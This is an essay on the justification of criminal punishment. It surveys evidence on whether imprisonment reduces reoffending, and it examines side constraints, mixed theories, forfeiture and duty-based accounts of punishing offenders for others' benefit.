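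Random assignment of judges offers a way round this. Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are stricter than others. In an invented example, strict judges imprison 60 of every 100 defendants and lenient judges imprison 40. Because cases are assigned by chance, the two groups of defendants should be alike on average. Five years later, 50 of every 100 defendants who had strict judges have reoffended, compared with 54 of every 100 who had lenient ones. The difference of 4 must come from the 20 people whom a strict judge would imprison and a lenient one wouldn't. Prison therefore lowered those people's chance of reoffending by 4 in 20, or 20 percentage points.

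The method works only if strict judges affect reoffending only by imprisoning more people, and not, for instance, by imposing heavier fines as well. It also requires that judges who are strict in general are not unusually lenient with some kinds of defendant. Its results apply only to borderline cases, in which some judges would choose prison and others would not. Every judge imprisons murderers, so the method cannot measure how prison affects murderers.

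Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues (2020), in *Incarceration, Recidivism and Employment*, studied Norwegian defendants whose cases were randomly assigned to stricter or more lenient judges. They found that, over five years, imprisonment lowered the probability of reoffending by 29 percentage points and the number of criminal charges by 11 per person. An ordinary statistical comparison of the same data associates imprisonment with more reoffending, which illustrates how misleading such comparisons can be.

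The fall in reoffending came from people who had no job before prison. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, also called *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment*, Bhuller and his co-authors explain that Norwegian prisons gave these people rehabilitation programmes, job training and help with re-entry, after which they were more likely to work. Imprisonment made no material difference to offending among the others, many of whom had a job to lose by going to prison. On this account, the jobless prisoners benefited more from the training and support than from the unpleasantness of prison. That leaves open whether the same help would have worked as well without imprisonment.

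Norway is an exception in this literature. Petrich, Pratt and colleagues combined 116 studies in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (2021) and concluded that custody has no effect on reoffending, or slightly increases it, compared with sentences such as probation. The result held for both stronger and weaker research designs. The College of Policing's *Imprisonment and other custodial sanctions*, a summary for British police forces, notes that the analysis found no conditions under which custody reduced reoffending.

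That finding doesn't refute the Norwegian study, because 78.3 per cent of the sample came from the United States and only 4.6 per cent from the Nordic countries (Irish Penal Reform Trust, 2021). An average over mostly American prisons is weak evidence about a Norwegian one. Loeffler and Nagin, in *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*, concentrate on designs that can support causal conclusions, such as random assignment of judges. Earlier reviews had estimated that prison after conviction has no effect or a slightly harmful one. Loeffler and Nagin see little change in that estimate, but growing evidence that detention before trial does harm. They also stress that effects differ between institutions and countries. Prisons may vary too much for there to be a single answer to whether prison reforms people.

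There is also no good evidence that longer prison stays do more good than short ones. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, an American advocacy group, quotes an earlier review in which Nagin and colleagues found "little convincing evidence" about how time in confinement affects reoffending. The Foundation cites this against the claim that long sentences make people worse, but it counts equally against the claim that they reform people.

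### Applying the three tests

Whether punishment achieves its ends depends on the punishment, how it is meant to work and the country. Holding active thieves in prison prevents theft where courts use prison sparingly. A definite threat of punishment deters many people who have recently left prison, and Norwegian prisons seem to reform people who had no work. There is much weaker evidence that adding years to already long sentences prevents crime, or that typical American prisons reform the people sent there. A judge who cites "public protection" for such a sentence needs to say how it is supposed to protect the public.

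The necessity test is harder to pass. If the aim is to prevent an offender from reoffending after release, Petrich and colleagues' results suggest that probation usually does at least as well as custody, and it burdens the offender less. Similarly, in the HOPE trial, ordinary probation supervision did as well as a more demanding regime. More police may deter the same crimes as a longer sentence, though police cost money and can burden innocent people too. Probation cannot replace prison completely, because it doesn't stop a determined burglar from committing more burglaries while serving it.

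The net benefit test requires adding up the good and bad effects of punishment. Roodman estimates that reducing imprisonment from American levels would have no net effect on crime outside prison, because the crimes that prison prevents while it holds people are about equal to those it adds by making them more likely to offend after release. He adds that even if prison did reduce crime, it would be unlikely to make people better off overall. This does not contradict the Italian findings. Counting jails as well as prisons, the United States held 673 people per 100,000 residents in 2015, while Italy held 103 just before its pardon, so an extra year of imprisonment could easily be worthwhile in Italy and wasteful in the United States.

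Some harms of punishment also appear much later than its benefits. *Parental Incarceration* follows the children of defendants who were randomly assigned to judges. When a parent's case went to a stricter judge, the children committed more crime as teenagers, got less education and were less likely to have jobs as adults. A study that stops after seven months, or even five years, would miss most of this.

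None of these studies compares a society that punishes crime with one that does not. The HOPE trial compared two kinds of probation, pardoned Italians still faced prison for new crimes, and the Norwegians whom lenient judges kept out of prison had still gone through a criminal court. Theft might soar if courts stopped punishing it, which would be a good reason to have some penalty for theft, but not to give a thief two years rather than two months. To justify the longer sentence by its effects, a legislature would need to know how much theft the extra 22 months prevent. Nagin's review listed the deterrent effect of shorter prison sentences among the things researchers still needed to estimate.

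## Moral limits on the pursuit of good ends

Knowing exactly how much crime each punishment prevents would not settle whether purposes alone can justify punishment. Suppose the town officials in the earlier example know this and have adopted the mild sanction, which does 8 units of harm to each person punished, while each offence does 10. They work out that if they also convict 20 people they know are innocent, potential offenders will think the police are catching more criminals and will commit 50 fewer offences. The false convictions would do 160 units of harm and prevent 500, so the town would gain 340 units overall.

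Street lighting does not solve the officials' problem. Lighting alone scores +1,000, better than the +740 for the mild sanction with false convictions. But in the most favourable case, a town with both the lighting and the sanction scored +1,340, and adding false convictions would raise that to +1,680 if they still prevented 50 offences there.

The pure purposive view implies that the officials should convict the 20 people unless they have a better option, whereas the constrained view rules out the convictions even if they would do the most good.

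### Rights as limits and rights as goals

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave this kind of moral limit its usual name, a "side constraint", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nobody may breach a side constraint, even to reduce the total number of breaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of a man who is about to murder three people. A bystander can stop him only by killing an innocent fourth person. Nozick thinks the bystander must not do it. The murderer will then have wronged three people, but the bystander will have wronged nobody. Each person's duty is to refrain from murder, not to minimize the number of murders.

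Someone who cared about rights only as a goal would disagree. Nozick called this position a "utilitarianism of rights", and according to LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, it would allow someone to punish a person he knows to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate even more rights. A side constraint also differs from giving harm to innocent people extra weight. If the town counted such harm ten times as much as other harm, it would reject the officials' plan, but it would accept the plan if the same 20 convictions prevented enough crime.

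| How the town protects innocent people | If 20 false convictions prevent 50 offences | If they prevent 200 offences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum of harms | Convict (160 against 500) | Convict (160 against 2,000) |
| Fewest violations of rights | Convict (20 against 50) | Convict (20 against 200) |
| Harm to the innocent counts tenfold | Do not convict (1,600 against 500) | Convict (1,600 against 2,000) |
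| Side constraint | Do not convict | Do not convict |

The second row assumes that each offence and each false conviction violates one person's rights equally badly.

The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) points out that Nozick does argue that people have such rights, though not until his third chapter. Critics sometimes accuse him of simply assuming it. He starts by observing that people often accept a loss now for a larger benefit later. A utilitarian seems to treat society in the same way, by accepting a loss to one member for a larger benefit to others. Nozick objects that there are only separate people, not a society that suffers the loss and then enjoys the benefit, and the person who bears the loss gets nothing back.

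This argument is weaker than it looks because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick points out, utilitarians do not have to believe in any such social being. They can say that it is rational to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and that a person who visits the dentist is applying this principle to a case in which all the suffering is his own. To answer them, Nozick needs to show that a benefit can make up for a cost only when both fall within one life. Even then, he would need to show that whoever imposes a loss on an innocent person wrongs him, because this does not follow from the claim that other people's gains cannot make up for the loss. According to the entry, Nozick's work suggests how to show this but does not make a compelling case for it. The case for side constraints therefore depends heavily on how convincing they are in particular examples.

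It is also unclear how strict these limits are. Nozick left open whether one might breach a constraint to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes him for sliding from the claim that rights limit the pursuit of good ends "to some extent" to the claim that they limit it "entirely". *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* distinguishes infringing a right (crossing the boundary it protects without permission) from violating it (doing so without a conclusive justification). Lightly hitting someone infringes his rights, but it may not violate them if it is the only way to save millions of lives.

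A constraint against convicting the innocent can give way to catastrophe and still differ from a strong reason to be weighed against the benefits. If it were only a strong reason, each prevented theft would bring the officials a little closer to justifying the conviction, and preventing enough thefts would justify it. A constraint that only a catastrophe can override need not give way to any number of ordinary thefts. Most people probably hold something like this less absolute view, and it is enough to reject the officials' plan.

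### The sheriff and the riot

The best-known example used against the pure purposive view comes from a 1957 article by the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. After a terrible crime in a small town, the residents are convinced that a certain man is guilty. The sheriff knows the man is innocent, but the residents will riot unless he is punished, and the only way to prevent the riot is to frame him.

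1. If ends and means settle everything about punishment, the sheriff should do whatever has the best results overall.
2. Framing the innocent man has the best results overall.
3. It would be wrong to frame him.
4. So ends and means do not settle everything about punishment.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the pure view has to reject one of them. The first nearly restates the view, though one can still argue about which results are best. McCloskey stipulates the second, so rejecting it amounts to saying that such cases do not happen. The third is a moral judgement, and Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, suggests reasons for it. Framing the man sacrifices him for other people's benefit. It also makes the right thing to do depend on how bloodthirsty the rioters are, and it uses the criminal law, which is supposed to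 respond to wrongs, to commit one.

### Accepting the result

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart reluctantly rejected the third premise and accepted that the sheriff should frame the man if doing so really would have the best results. This is less outrageous than it sounds, because a moral theory that never contradicted common opinion could not be used to criticise it. People's reactions to far-fetched stories may also be unreliable, since people formed them in ordinary life, where framing someone usually ends badly.

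Byas reports another argument for accepting the result, from the philosopher Kai Nielsen. If punishing an innocent person were the only way to prevent the destruction of the universe, it would be hard to oppose the punishment. This is a good argument against an absolute prohibition, but it gives Smart little support, because someone who would frame a man to save the universe can consistently refuse to frame him to prevent some burglaries. Under the pure view, the town's officials should convict 20 innocent people for a gain of 340 units, even though no catastrophe threatens, and they should do so for a gain of one unit if nothing else did better.

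### Doubting the officials

Most defenders of the pure view would rather reject the second premise. Nielsen argued that the truth would eventually come out. People would then stop trusting verdicts, mobs would learn that threats work, and less scrupulous judges would feel free to convict innocent people in other cases. If exposure would do 5,000 units of harm, the officials' plan does more harm than good on average once the chance of exposure is above about 7 per cent, and 20 false convictions would be hard to keep secret.

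The British philosopher R. M. Hare added that officials cannot reliably recognise the rare cases in which punishing an innocent person would be for the best. Suppose that officials who allow themselves to frame people do so ten times. They are right twice, gaining the town 340 units each time, and wrong eight times, losing it 100 units each time. The town ends up 120 units worse off than if they had framed no one. Officials who rule out punishing innocent people will therefore achieve more than officials who calculate. John Rawls also defended rules against case-by-case calculation, but his reason was that punishment is a practice whose rules define what officials are doing.

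In *Framed*, Binder and Smith argue that the standard objection, that utilitarianism could justify framing an innocent person, misunderstands Bentham. On their reading, his utilitarianism was mainly about designing a government that could identify the public good accurately, pursue it faithfully, and let the public see that it was doing so. Such a government could not deceive the public, so it could not frame anyone.

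These replies give real officials excellent reasons not to frame people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' objection that the replies still make the wrongness of punishing an innocent person depend on the effects. Hare's argument protects the innocent man because sheriffs make mistakes, so it would protect him less from a sheriff who made fewer. That seems wrong, because the man's complaint is that he didn't commit the crime, and this complaint does not get weaker as the sheriff gets better at predicting riots.

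A purposive reasoner might answer that officials will always be fallible, so a protection that depends on their fallibility is secure enough. This is a fair answer for cases of framing. It works less well for a problem that Byas takes from the philosopher Saul Smilansky, in which a legislature openly punishes more innocent people by lowering the standard of proof, without deceiving anyone or picking out a particular innocent person. Suppose that with a lower standard the town's courts would convict 30 more guilty people and 20 more innocent ones each year, and that this would prevent 50 offences. The extra punishments would do 400 units of harm and prevent 500, so the change would reduce total harm. Smilansky thought that something like this might be true, because an innocent person may be much more likely to be a victim of crime than to be wrongly convicted.

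His example is also a problem for the constrained view. A rule against punishing people one knows to be innocent does not forbid the lower standard, because nobody knows which of the convicted people are innocent. The constraint also can't forbid every policy that will foreseeably lead to wrongful convictions, since any court system will do so. Defenders of side constraints can argue, as Smilansky does, that simply adding up costs and benefits gives too little weight to the risk to innocent people. But they also need to say how much risk is acceptable, and they can't work that out from a prohibition on framing people.

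### Enriching the end

Another response still justifies punishment by its purpose, but changes the purpose. In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), the criminologist John Braithwaite and the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that the criminal law should promote "dominion", a kind of freedom that means being secure against other people's power to interfere with one's life at will. A person with a kind master lacks this freedom, because the master could change his mind.

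False convictions look much worse when we count lost dominion than when we add up pain. The 20 people wrongly convicted lose their dominion when they go to prison. If everyone else learned that officials were willing to convict the innocent, they would lose some of theirs too, since obeying the law would no longer keep them safe. Braithwaite and Pettit can therefore explain why a state should bind its officials with strict rules, and why it matters that citizens know about those rules.

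Yet dominion is still something to promote, so the dominion of several people can outweigh that of one. A rioting mob also has the power to interfere with people at will, so if the sheriff can keep his secret, framing one man might preserve more dominion than allowing the riot. The same problem arises for any good added to the list of ends. If the end is that as few innocent people as possible suffer punishment, and the mob would otherwise lynch five of them, the sheriff should frame one. Choosing a better end makes such cases rarer, which is valuable, but the innocent man's protection still depends on what the mob would do to other people.

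### Hart and Roxin

Hart justified punishment by its purpose but did not derive all of its limits from that purpose. He held that officials must not deliberately punish innocent people or punish guilty people excessively, even when doing so would reduce crime. Philosophers usually call this view a mixed theory.

Hart's view depends on a distinction that Benn drew in *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, between guilt as a necessary condition for punishment and guilt as a sufficient one. Hart holds that guilt is necessary but not sufficient, because a state that could achieve nothing by punishing a guilty person would have no reason to do so.

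The German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin took a similar view of the severity of punishment. He held that the purpose of punishment is to prevent crime, and that an offender's culpability sets a maximum sentence but is not itself a reason to punish. Suppose an offender's culpability would allow at most two years in prison. If preventing further crime would take five years, the court may still impose no more than two. If six months would be enough, it should impose six months. This rule would forbid von Liszt's open-ended sentences, since the prisoner would have to be released after two years even if the prison board thought him unreformed.

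However, Roxin's limit applies only to punishment. German law also allows courts to keep some dangerous offenders in preventive detention after their sentences end, and culpability does not limit how long that detention lasts. If the limit exists to protect individuals from the state's pursuit of safety, it is not obvious why the state should be able to avoid it by detaining a person for a different official reason.

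Mixed theories also need to apply their limits to the right officials. Byas criticises versions in which legislators think only about consequences while judges think only about guilt. The philosopher Matthew Altman defends a theory of this type, partly because legislatures are better placed to predict a policy's effects and courts to find out what a particular person did. But a mob can threaten a legislature as easily as a sheriff. In one of Byas's examples, vigilantes whom the police cannot stop will attack blasphemers unless the state makes blasphemy a crime. A law that mostly imposes fines would satisfy enough vigilantes to prevent the violence. If legislators consider only consequences, they should pass the law, and judges will then convict people who are guilty under it but have done nothing that the state ought to punish.

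In another example, a humane governing party can stay in power only by introducing brutal punishments that do more harm than good. If it loses, its opponents will introduce worse ones. Here too, legislators who consider only consequences should introduce the brutal punishments. Byas argues that a pure consequentialist could say about the sheriff whatever a mixed theorist says about these cases.

A mixed theorist can avoid this by holding legislatures to the same limits as judges. But a rule against punishing anyone the law counts as innocent will not be enough, because the legislature decides whom the law counts as innocent. The limit has to come from outside the law, and the theorist then needs to say what explains it.

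### Whom to punish

The most obvious explanation of why it is wrong to punish innocent people is that they don't deserve it. But someone who thinks desert is no reason to punish may not want to rely on it even as a limit on punishment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal punishment considers it unclear whether a mixed theory can do without desert.

Hart's own explanation was that it is unfair to punish people who lacked either the ability or a fair opportunity to obey the law. The sheriff punished the framed man even though he had obeyed the law, so the man had no opportunity to avoid punishment. This principle doesn't depend on whether guilty people ought to suffer. It also rules out punishing people under laws that did not exist when they acted, and it excuses the insane without relying on Bentham's doubtful claim that punishing them would deter nobody.

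Fair opportunity is not sufficient, though. Suppose a state announces that it will imprison the brother of any convicted thief for a month unless the brother moves to another town. He has clear notice and can avoid prison by leaving, but he has still done nothing wrong. The blasphemy law has the same defect, because it fines people who have done nothing wrong, even though they could avoid the fine by keeping quiet. So the limit must also depend on what the person did, not only on whether he could have avoided the punishment.

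Punishment condemns the person punished, and this supplies part of what is missing. To punish the brother as a wrongdoer is to accuse him of something he hasn't done, and officials who know this are lying about him. One can object to that lie without thinking that real wrongdoers ought to suffer. A retributivist might reply that if the state may truthfully condemn only wrongdoers, then only wrongdoers deserve condemnation, so the argument still relies on desert. This is partly right, but deserving condemnation is much less than deserving prison, and it may be all that a limit on whom to punish requires. If the state openly imprisoned the brother without condemning him, it would not be lying, and the objection would have to be Nozick's, that imprisoning him sacrifices one person for the benefit of others.

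### How much to punish

Limits on severity are harder to explain without desert. Requiring that people have a fair opportunity to avoid punishment does not help much, because a shoplifter facing a published ten-year sentence could easily have avoided it by not stealing.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Ordinal proportionality requires more serious offences to carry heavier sentences, as with murder and shoplifting, and equally serious offences to carry equally severe ones. Cardinal proportionality requires a sentence to suit the offence itself, however other offences are punished. Prison for jaywalking would fail this standard even in a country that punished every other offence more harshly.

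Bentham's purposive argument for part of ordinal proportionality is that a robber who faces a murderer's sentence has little reason to stop at robbery. The same argument underlies the worry about three-strikes laws. But it supports a scale of five years for shoplifting, 20 for robbery and life for murder just as well as a scale of a fine, three years and 15 years. To rule out the harsher scale, a purposive reasoner has to show that the extra years do not prevent enough crime to be worthwhile. Current research on long sentences makes that easy to argue, but this reasoning would not protect a shoplifter in a country where five-year sentences did prevent enough crime.

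A better explanation of cardinal proportionality starts from self-defence. A shopkeeper may not shoot a thief to save a chocolate bar, even if shooting is the only way to save it. Whatever the thief deserves, shooting is wrong because he would lose far more than the shopkeeper would. Twenty years in prison for stealing a bicycle seems wrong for the same reason.

A proportionality limit has to specify what the sentence is compared with. If sentencing a thief to 20 years would prevent thousands of other thefts, the sentence might not be disproportionate to that benefit. The limit works only if the court compares the sentence with the thief's own offence, and a mixed theorist has to explain why the other thefts do not count. One explanation is that the thief is answerable for what he did and not for what strangers may do later. Like desert, this makes the maximum sentence depend on the offender's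 own wrong, but it doesn't imply that his suffering is in any way good. Whether it can be right to punish him at all in order to deter those strangers is a separate problem about using people as means.

du Bois-Pedain, in *Punishment as an Inclusionary Practice*, finds a limit in the offender's continuing membership of the community. She compares sentencing to what a mother does when her teenage son steals from her purse. She may ground him for four weekends and make him work off the money, but they will go on living together, so the punishment has to set terms on which they can. In the same way, she argues, a liberal state must treat an offender as a fellow citizen whose prospects still matter. A proportionate sentence therefore takes account of what the punishment will do to the offender as well as how serious the offence was. This gives a good reason to reject sentences that wreck a person's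 life. It gives less help in choosing between one year and two, since a citizen can return to ordinary life after either.

Theorists who pursue punishment's purposes within moral limits cannot derive exact maximum sentences from their principles, but neither can retributivists, so this is no reason to prefer desert. A retributivist who says that a burglar deserves punishment in proportion to the burglary still has to decide how many months are proportionate. The criminologist Michael Tonry has criticised the idea that courts can sort offenders into a manageable number of groups that deserve the same sentence. The same ten-year term may be much worse for a frail parent of young children than for a healthy young man without children.

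### Are mixed theories ad hoc?

Critics such as the philosopher Whitley Kaufman complain that mixed theories are ad hoc. Mixed theorists say that punishment is justified by its good effects, but they add a rule against punishing the innocent to deal with the sheriff case, and another against savage sentences when someone raises those. Adding an exception for each counterexample doesn't explain why those punishments are wrong.

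But one can reasonably have one reason to do something and a different reason to limit how one does it. The purpose of medical research is to gain knowledge, but researchers must not experiment on people without their consent, even when they would learn more. The requirement of consent does not follow from the value of knowledge, and nobody thinks this makes it ad hoc. A limit is ad hoc if it has no support apart from the counterexample it was meant to deal with. Hart's principle of fair opportunity has other support, because it also explains what is wrong with retroactive laws and with punishing the insane. So does the objection to sacrificing one person for others, which applies to doctors and generals as well as sheriffs. The limits on severity are more open to Kaufman's complaint, especially if the theorist can support them only with the feeling that a sentence is too long.

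Byas raises a related dilemma for mixed theorists who use desert as a limit. Many of them reject ordinary retributivism because they think nobody can measure what people deserve independently of the law. If they are right, a legislature cannot use desert to decide how severe a sentence may be. If desert can be measured, a retributivist can use it to set sentences directly, and it is unclear what role remains for the mixed theory.

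The first half of this dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who argues that desert is unmeasurable, although a limit may need only a rough estimate. A court can know that 20 years is far too long for stealing a bicycle without knowing exactly how long would be right. The second half is less convincing, because being able to measure a maximum does not make it a target. Fire regulations that allow 300 people into a theatre give the manager no reason to fill it. Similarly, a mixed theorist could measure exactly what a thief deserved and still see no reason to punish him unless it would do some good.

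## Whether offenders may be harmed for the benefit of others

If the only reason to punish a thief is the good that punishment would do, he is harmed mostly for the benefit of other people. He loses his liberty so that less is stolen from shopkeepers. This is awkward for the constrained purposive view, which forbids officials to frame an innocent man partly because they would be sacrificing him for other people's benefit. A court that imprisons a guilty thief to deter others seems to sacrifice him in the same way.

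### The means principle

The objection comes from Immanuel Kant's rule that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Applied to harm, the rule becomes the means principle:

1. It is wrong to harm a person merely as a means to other people's good.
2. A court that punishes someone in order to deter others harms him merely as a means to their good.
3. So it is wrong to punish anyone in order to deter others.

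Neither premise is limited to innocent people. If the argument works, people who hold the constrained view might still defend locking up dangerous offenders, but they can no longer appeal to deterring the general public, one of their main reasons for punishment.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought a state could consider the benefits of punishment as long as it punished only the guilty. He also thought the guilty deserve punishment, which explains why guilt makes a difference. Someone who thinks only good ends give reasons to punish needs another explanation.

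Saying that a thief is not used "merely" as a means does not justify harming him for the benefit of others. A surgeon who kills a patient for his organs still uses him merely as a means, even if the surgeon picks him by a fair lottery and gives him an anaesthetic. Similarly, a fair trial and a decent cell show the thief some regard, but the court still harms him for the sake of strangers.

G. W. F. Hegel objected in 1821 that deterrence treats a man like a dog at which someone raises a stick. On this view, the law should give people the real reason not to burgle, which is that burglary wrongs the householder, but a threat gives them only a reason to be afraid. Later critics extended the objection to other aims of punishment, arguing that reform treats offenders as objects to reshape and that incapacitation takes away choices that responsible people should make for themselves.

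Hoskins has a good reply to Hegel's complaint that deterrence treats people like dogs threatened with a stick. A legal system can declare that burglary is wrong, condemn burglars at trial, and also threaten the people whom none of this persuades. But the reply does not help with the means principle. Unlike Hegel's dog owner, who threatens the dog he wants to influence, a court that imposes a deterrent sentence harms one person to influence others, even if the state also explains to the public why burglary is wrong.

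### A burglar who will never reoffend

Suppose Frank broke into Ruth's house and stole her jewellery. He has since changed his life, and everyone involved knows for certain that he will never commit another crime. Prison would therefore neither reform him nor protect anyone from him. But the case is in the news, and his sentence will affect how many burglaries other people commit next year.

| What happens | Burglaries by other people next year |
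|---|---|
| Frank never burgles Ruth | 100 |
| Frank burgles Ruth and goes free | 103 |
| Frank burgles Ruth and spends a year in prison | 93 |

Real sentences rarely have such clear effects. But if a year in prison passes the tests of effectiveness, necessity and net benefit, and is not too severe for the burglary, the only remaining question is whether the court may use Frank to prevent those ten burglaries.

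Most philosophers who defend harming offenders for the benefit of others argue in two steps. They first argue, without appealing to the good effects of punishment, that a crime makes the offender liable to treatment that would otherwise wrong him. This is the hard step. They then cite the good effects as the reason to treat him that way.

### Forfeiture

The American philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman argues that no purpose, however important, can by itself make punishment permissible. According to Dolinko's review of Wellman's 2017 book, *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment*, Wellman holds instead that people who culpably violate someone's rights, or try to, forfeit their own right against proportionate punishment. On this view, punishing them violates no right, whatever the reason for doing it.

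Bell, in *Rights Reclamation*, separates two versions of the forfeiture theory. On the weak version, forfeiture is necessary for permissible punishment, but the punisher also needs a worthwhile aim. On the strong version, which Wellman defends, forfeiture is enough. The weak version fits the constrained purposive view well, because the offender has forfeited the right against being punished and the good effects of punishment supply the reason to punish.

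If this is right, Frank has forfeited his right against a year in prison, and the court may use that year to deter others even though he has reformed. Bell imagines a sadistic killer who receives a drug in prison that gives him normal compassion and deep regret. Bell admits that the case makes him hesitate, but he concludes that the killer lost his rights because of what he did, not because of his character, so a better character does not restore them. The state may have strong reasons to release the killer early, but it would not violate his rights by refusing. Bell also thinks that time does not restore rights, so an outlaw who thawed out after 150 years frozen in a pond would still be liable to punishment.

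Serving a proportionate sentence restores an offender's right against punishment. Bell argues that remorseful compensation can do so too. He describes an arsonist who burns down a writer's empty retreat, repents, and, before she finds out, rebuilds it exactly as it was. If Frank returned the jewellery with real remorse and made up for Ruth's distress, he might regain some or all of his right against punishment. A year in prison could then violate his rights even though it would still prevent ten burglaries.

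Forfeiture theorists have more trouble explaining how much people forfeit. Wellman says that offenders need not lose the same right they violated, so torturers need not be tortured, and that the loss is proportionate to the wrong. But this assumes a standard of proportion without providing one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that if a burglar and a murderer both forfeit a general right against punishment, something else has to explain why the burglar's sentence must be lighter.

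It is also unclear against whom offenders lose their rights. Wellman thinks forfeiture in itself leaves anyone free to punish, and he uses a separate political argument to rule out vigilantes in legitimate states. Bell agrees that anyone may punish where there is no state, so Ruth's forgiveness could not protect Frank from everyone else.

The most serious objection to forfeiture theory is that it assumes what it is supposed to prove. John Simmons, a philosopher who defends forfeiture himself, noticed that "the criminal has forfeited his rights" can sound like another way of saying that punishing him is justified. Dolinko thinks Wellman never solves this problem. Wellman replies that every argument has to start from some premise and that the forfeiture claim is intuitively appealing. Bell adds that there is nothing mysterious about having rights on condition that we respect other people's.

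This reply has some force, since most people already accept forfeiture in self-defence. If Frank had attacked Ruth with a knife, she could have injured him without violating his rights. But as Bell points out, an attacker regains his right not to be injured as soon as he stops being a threat, so Frank would have regained his long before his trial. The theory can justify his sentence only if the loss lasts longer, and self-defence gives no reason to think it does.

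*The Unilateral Authority Theory of Punishment* offers a possible explanation of why offenders may be harmed for the benefit of others. People ordinarily have to respect each other's authority when deciding how to deal with one another. A wrongdoer who ignores his victim's authority frees her from having to respect his. This may explain why Frank's victim, Ruth, no longer has to negotiate with him, but it less clearly explains why Frank may be imprisoned to benefit people he did not wrong.

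The same gap appears in what Wellman calls the problem of relatedness. In one example, Lucretia has committed a crime that nobody suspects, and the authorities frame her for a different one. If she has forfeited her right against a year in prison, does the false conviction wrong her? Wellman also considers a thug who cuts a stranger's throat for fun, without knowing that his victim is a murderer who has forfeited her right to life. Wellman cannot accept that the thug acts permissibly, so he concludes that wrongdoers forfeit only their right against punishment, not their right against harsh treatment in general.

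This seems the right conclusion, but it makes deterrence harder to defend. Suppose doctors could save ten strangers from serious illness by confining Frank for a year of medical tests. On Wellman's restricted version, they may not do this, because the tests would not be punishment. Yet the court may confine him for a year to save ten strangers from burglary. In both cases Frank suffers and strangers benefit, and the word "forfeiture" does not explain why only the second is permissible.

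### The duty to protect

The British legal philosopher Victor Tadros tries to explain this in *The Ends of Harm* (2011). In *Response to Blumenson* (2015), a reply to the legal scholar Eric Blumenson, he accepts that offenders lose rights but calls the usual forfeiture theories superficial because they do not say why. He argues that a person generally loses the right not to be used for some end only if he has a duty to serve that end, or would have one if he were able to. Suppose a man kills one of a woman's two children. Tadros thinks that she may kill him if that is the only way to save the other child. Although she would be using him as a means, she would be doing so to protect someone he already has a duty to protect.

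Kimberly Ferzan sets out how an offender acquires such a duty in *Rethinking The Ends of Harm*. The offender starts with a duty not to harm his victim. If he breaches it, he has a duty to prevent the harm, so a gunman would have to jump in front of his own bullet. If he fails, he has a duty to put things right. Frank can replace Ruth's jewellery, but he cannot undo the break-in, and Tadros argues that the best substitute is often protection from future crimes. Punishing Frank provides this protection by deterring other people.

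But most of the burglaries that Frank's sentence prevents would have been in other people's houses. According to Jotwell, Tadros answers that offenders can in effect exchange duties. Suppose another burglar, Carl, has robbed Omar. Imprisoning Frank deters people who might burgle Omar, and imprisoning Carl deters people who might burgle Ruth. Each burglar then protects the other's victim, so both victims get the protection they are owed, and the state is in the best position to organise the exchange. Ruth loses control over how Frank discharges his duty to her, but Tadros thinks this is little to ask, because she benefits from the system and has duties to protect other people too.

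Frank's reform does not discharge his duty, since resolving never to burgle again only means that he will stop adding to it. But what he has done for Ruth counts towards it. Tadros imagines a gang member who attacks a woman, realises he has done wrong, and is badly hurt defending her from the rest of the gang. He may already have suffered so much for her sake that it would be wrong to punish him. If Frank had been seriously injured while stopping another burglar at Ruth's door, the court might have to let him go.

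Tadros sets a maximum on the total harm that an offender may have to bear for his wrong, including the harm of paying compensation, so a payment that impoverished Frank would leave less of that maximum for prison. Tadros sets no maximum on the benefit that an offender may have to provide, so a rich burglar cannot avoid prison by paying Ruth in full with money he will never miss. Bell's account is more favorable to the burglar if he is genuinely sorry.

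Ferzan objects that if Frank owes Ruth a duty, she should decide how he fulfils it, and she might want him to wash her car instead of going to prison. Tadros answers that a duty to bear some cost for one purpose is not a duty to bear it for every purpose. Someone who promises to deliver a television must put up with the drive to the buyer's house, but the buyer can't demand the same drive for another reason. Significant harm to an offender must also be proportionate to the good it does, and a clean car is not important enough. Tadros's appeal to duty also gives him a better answer than Wellman's to the problem of medical tests, because he can ask whether the person tested owes the patients anything, as Frank perhaps would if he had poisoned them.

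The legal scholar Larry Alexander (2012) argues in *Can Self-Defense Justify Punishment?* that, without desert, basing punishment on duties to victims leads to punishments that badly mismatch offenders' culpability. He also argues that this view cannot account for incomplete crimes. If Frank had tried Ruth's door, found it locked and gone home without her ever knowing, he would seem to have nothing to put right. Tadros can partly answer the first objection, since he thinks that a more blameworthy wrong creates a stronger duty. In response to the second, he could say that Frank wronged Ruth by exposing her to a risk, but it is harder to see why Frank should still owe her substantial protection once the risk is over.

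*Innocence Lost* (2017) raises a deeper problem, arguing that in extreme circumstances the duty view cannot morally distinguish permissibly punishing the guilty from permissibly punishing the innocent. Innocent people also have duties to protect others. Someone who can pull a child out of a pond must do so even if it means missing a day's work, and Tadros himself believes that people have extensive duties of this kind, which the state may enforce. The duty view therefore seems to permit a court to send an innocent woman to jail for a day if that is the only way it can save a child's life.

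Tadros can reply that wrongdoing creates a far more demanding duty, so the argument would not justify imprisoning an innocent person for a year for the sake of ten houses. But then guilt affects only how much a person can be required to bear, and many people think it matters in a more basic way. A defender of the duty view could add that punishing the woman would falsely condemn her, which her duty to help others does not require her to accept. The state might still be allowed to detain her for a day without condemning her. That may be acceptable if a life depended on it, since it resembles a short quarantine.

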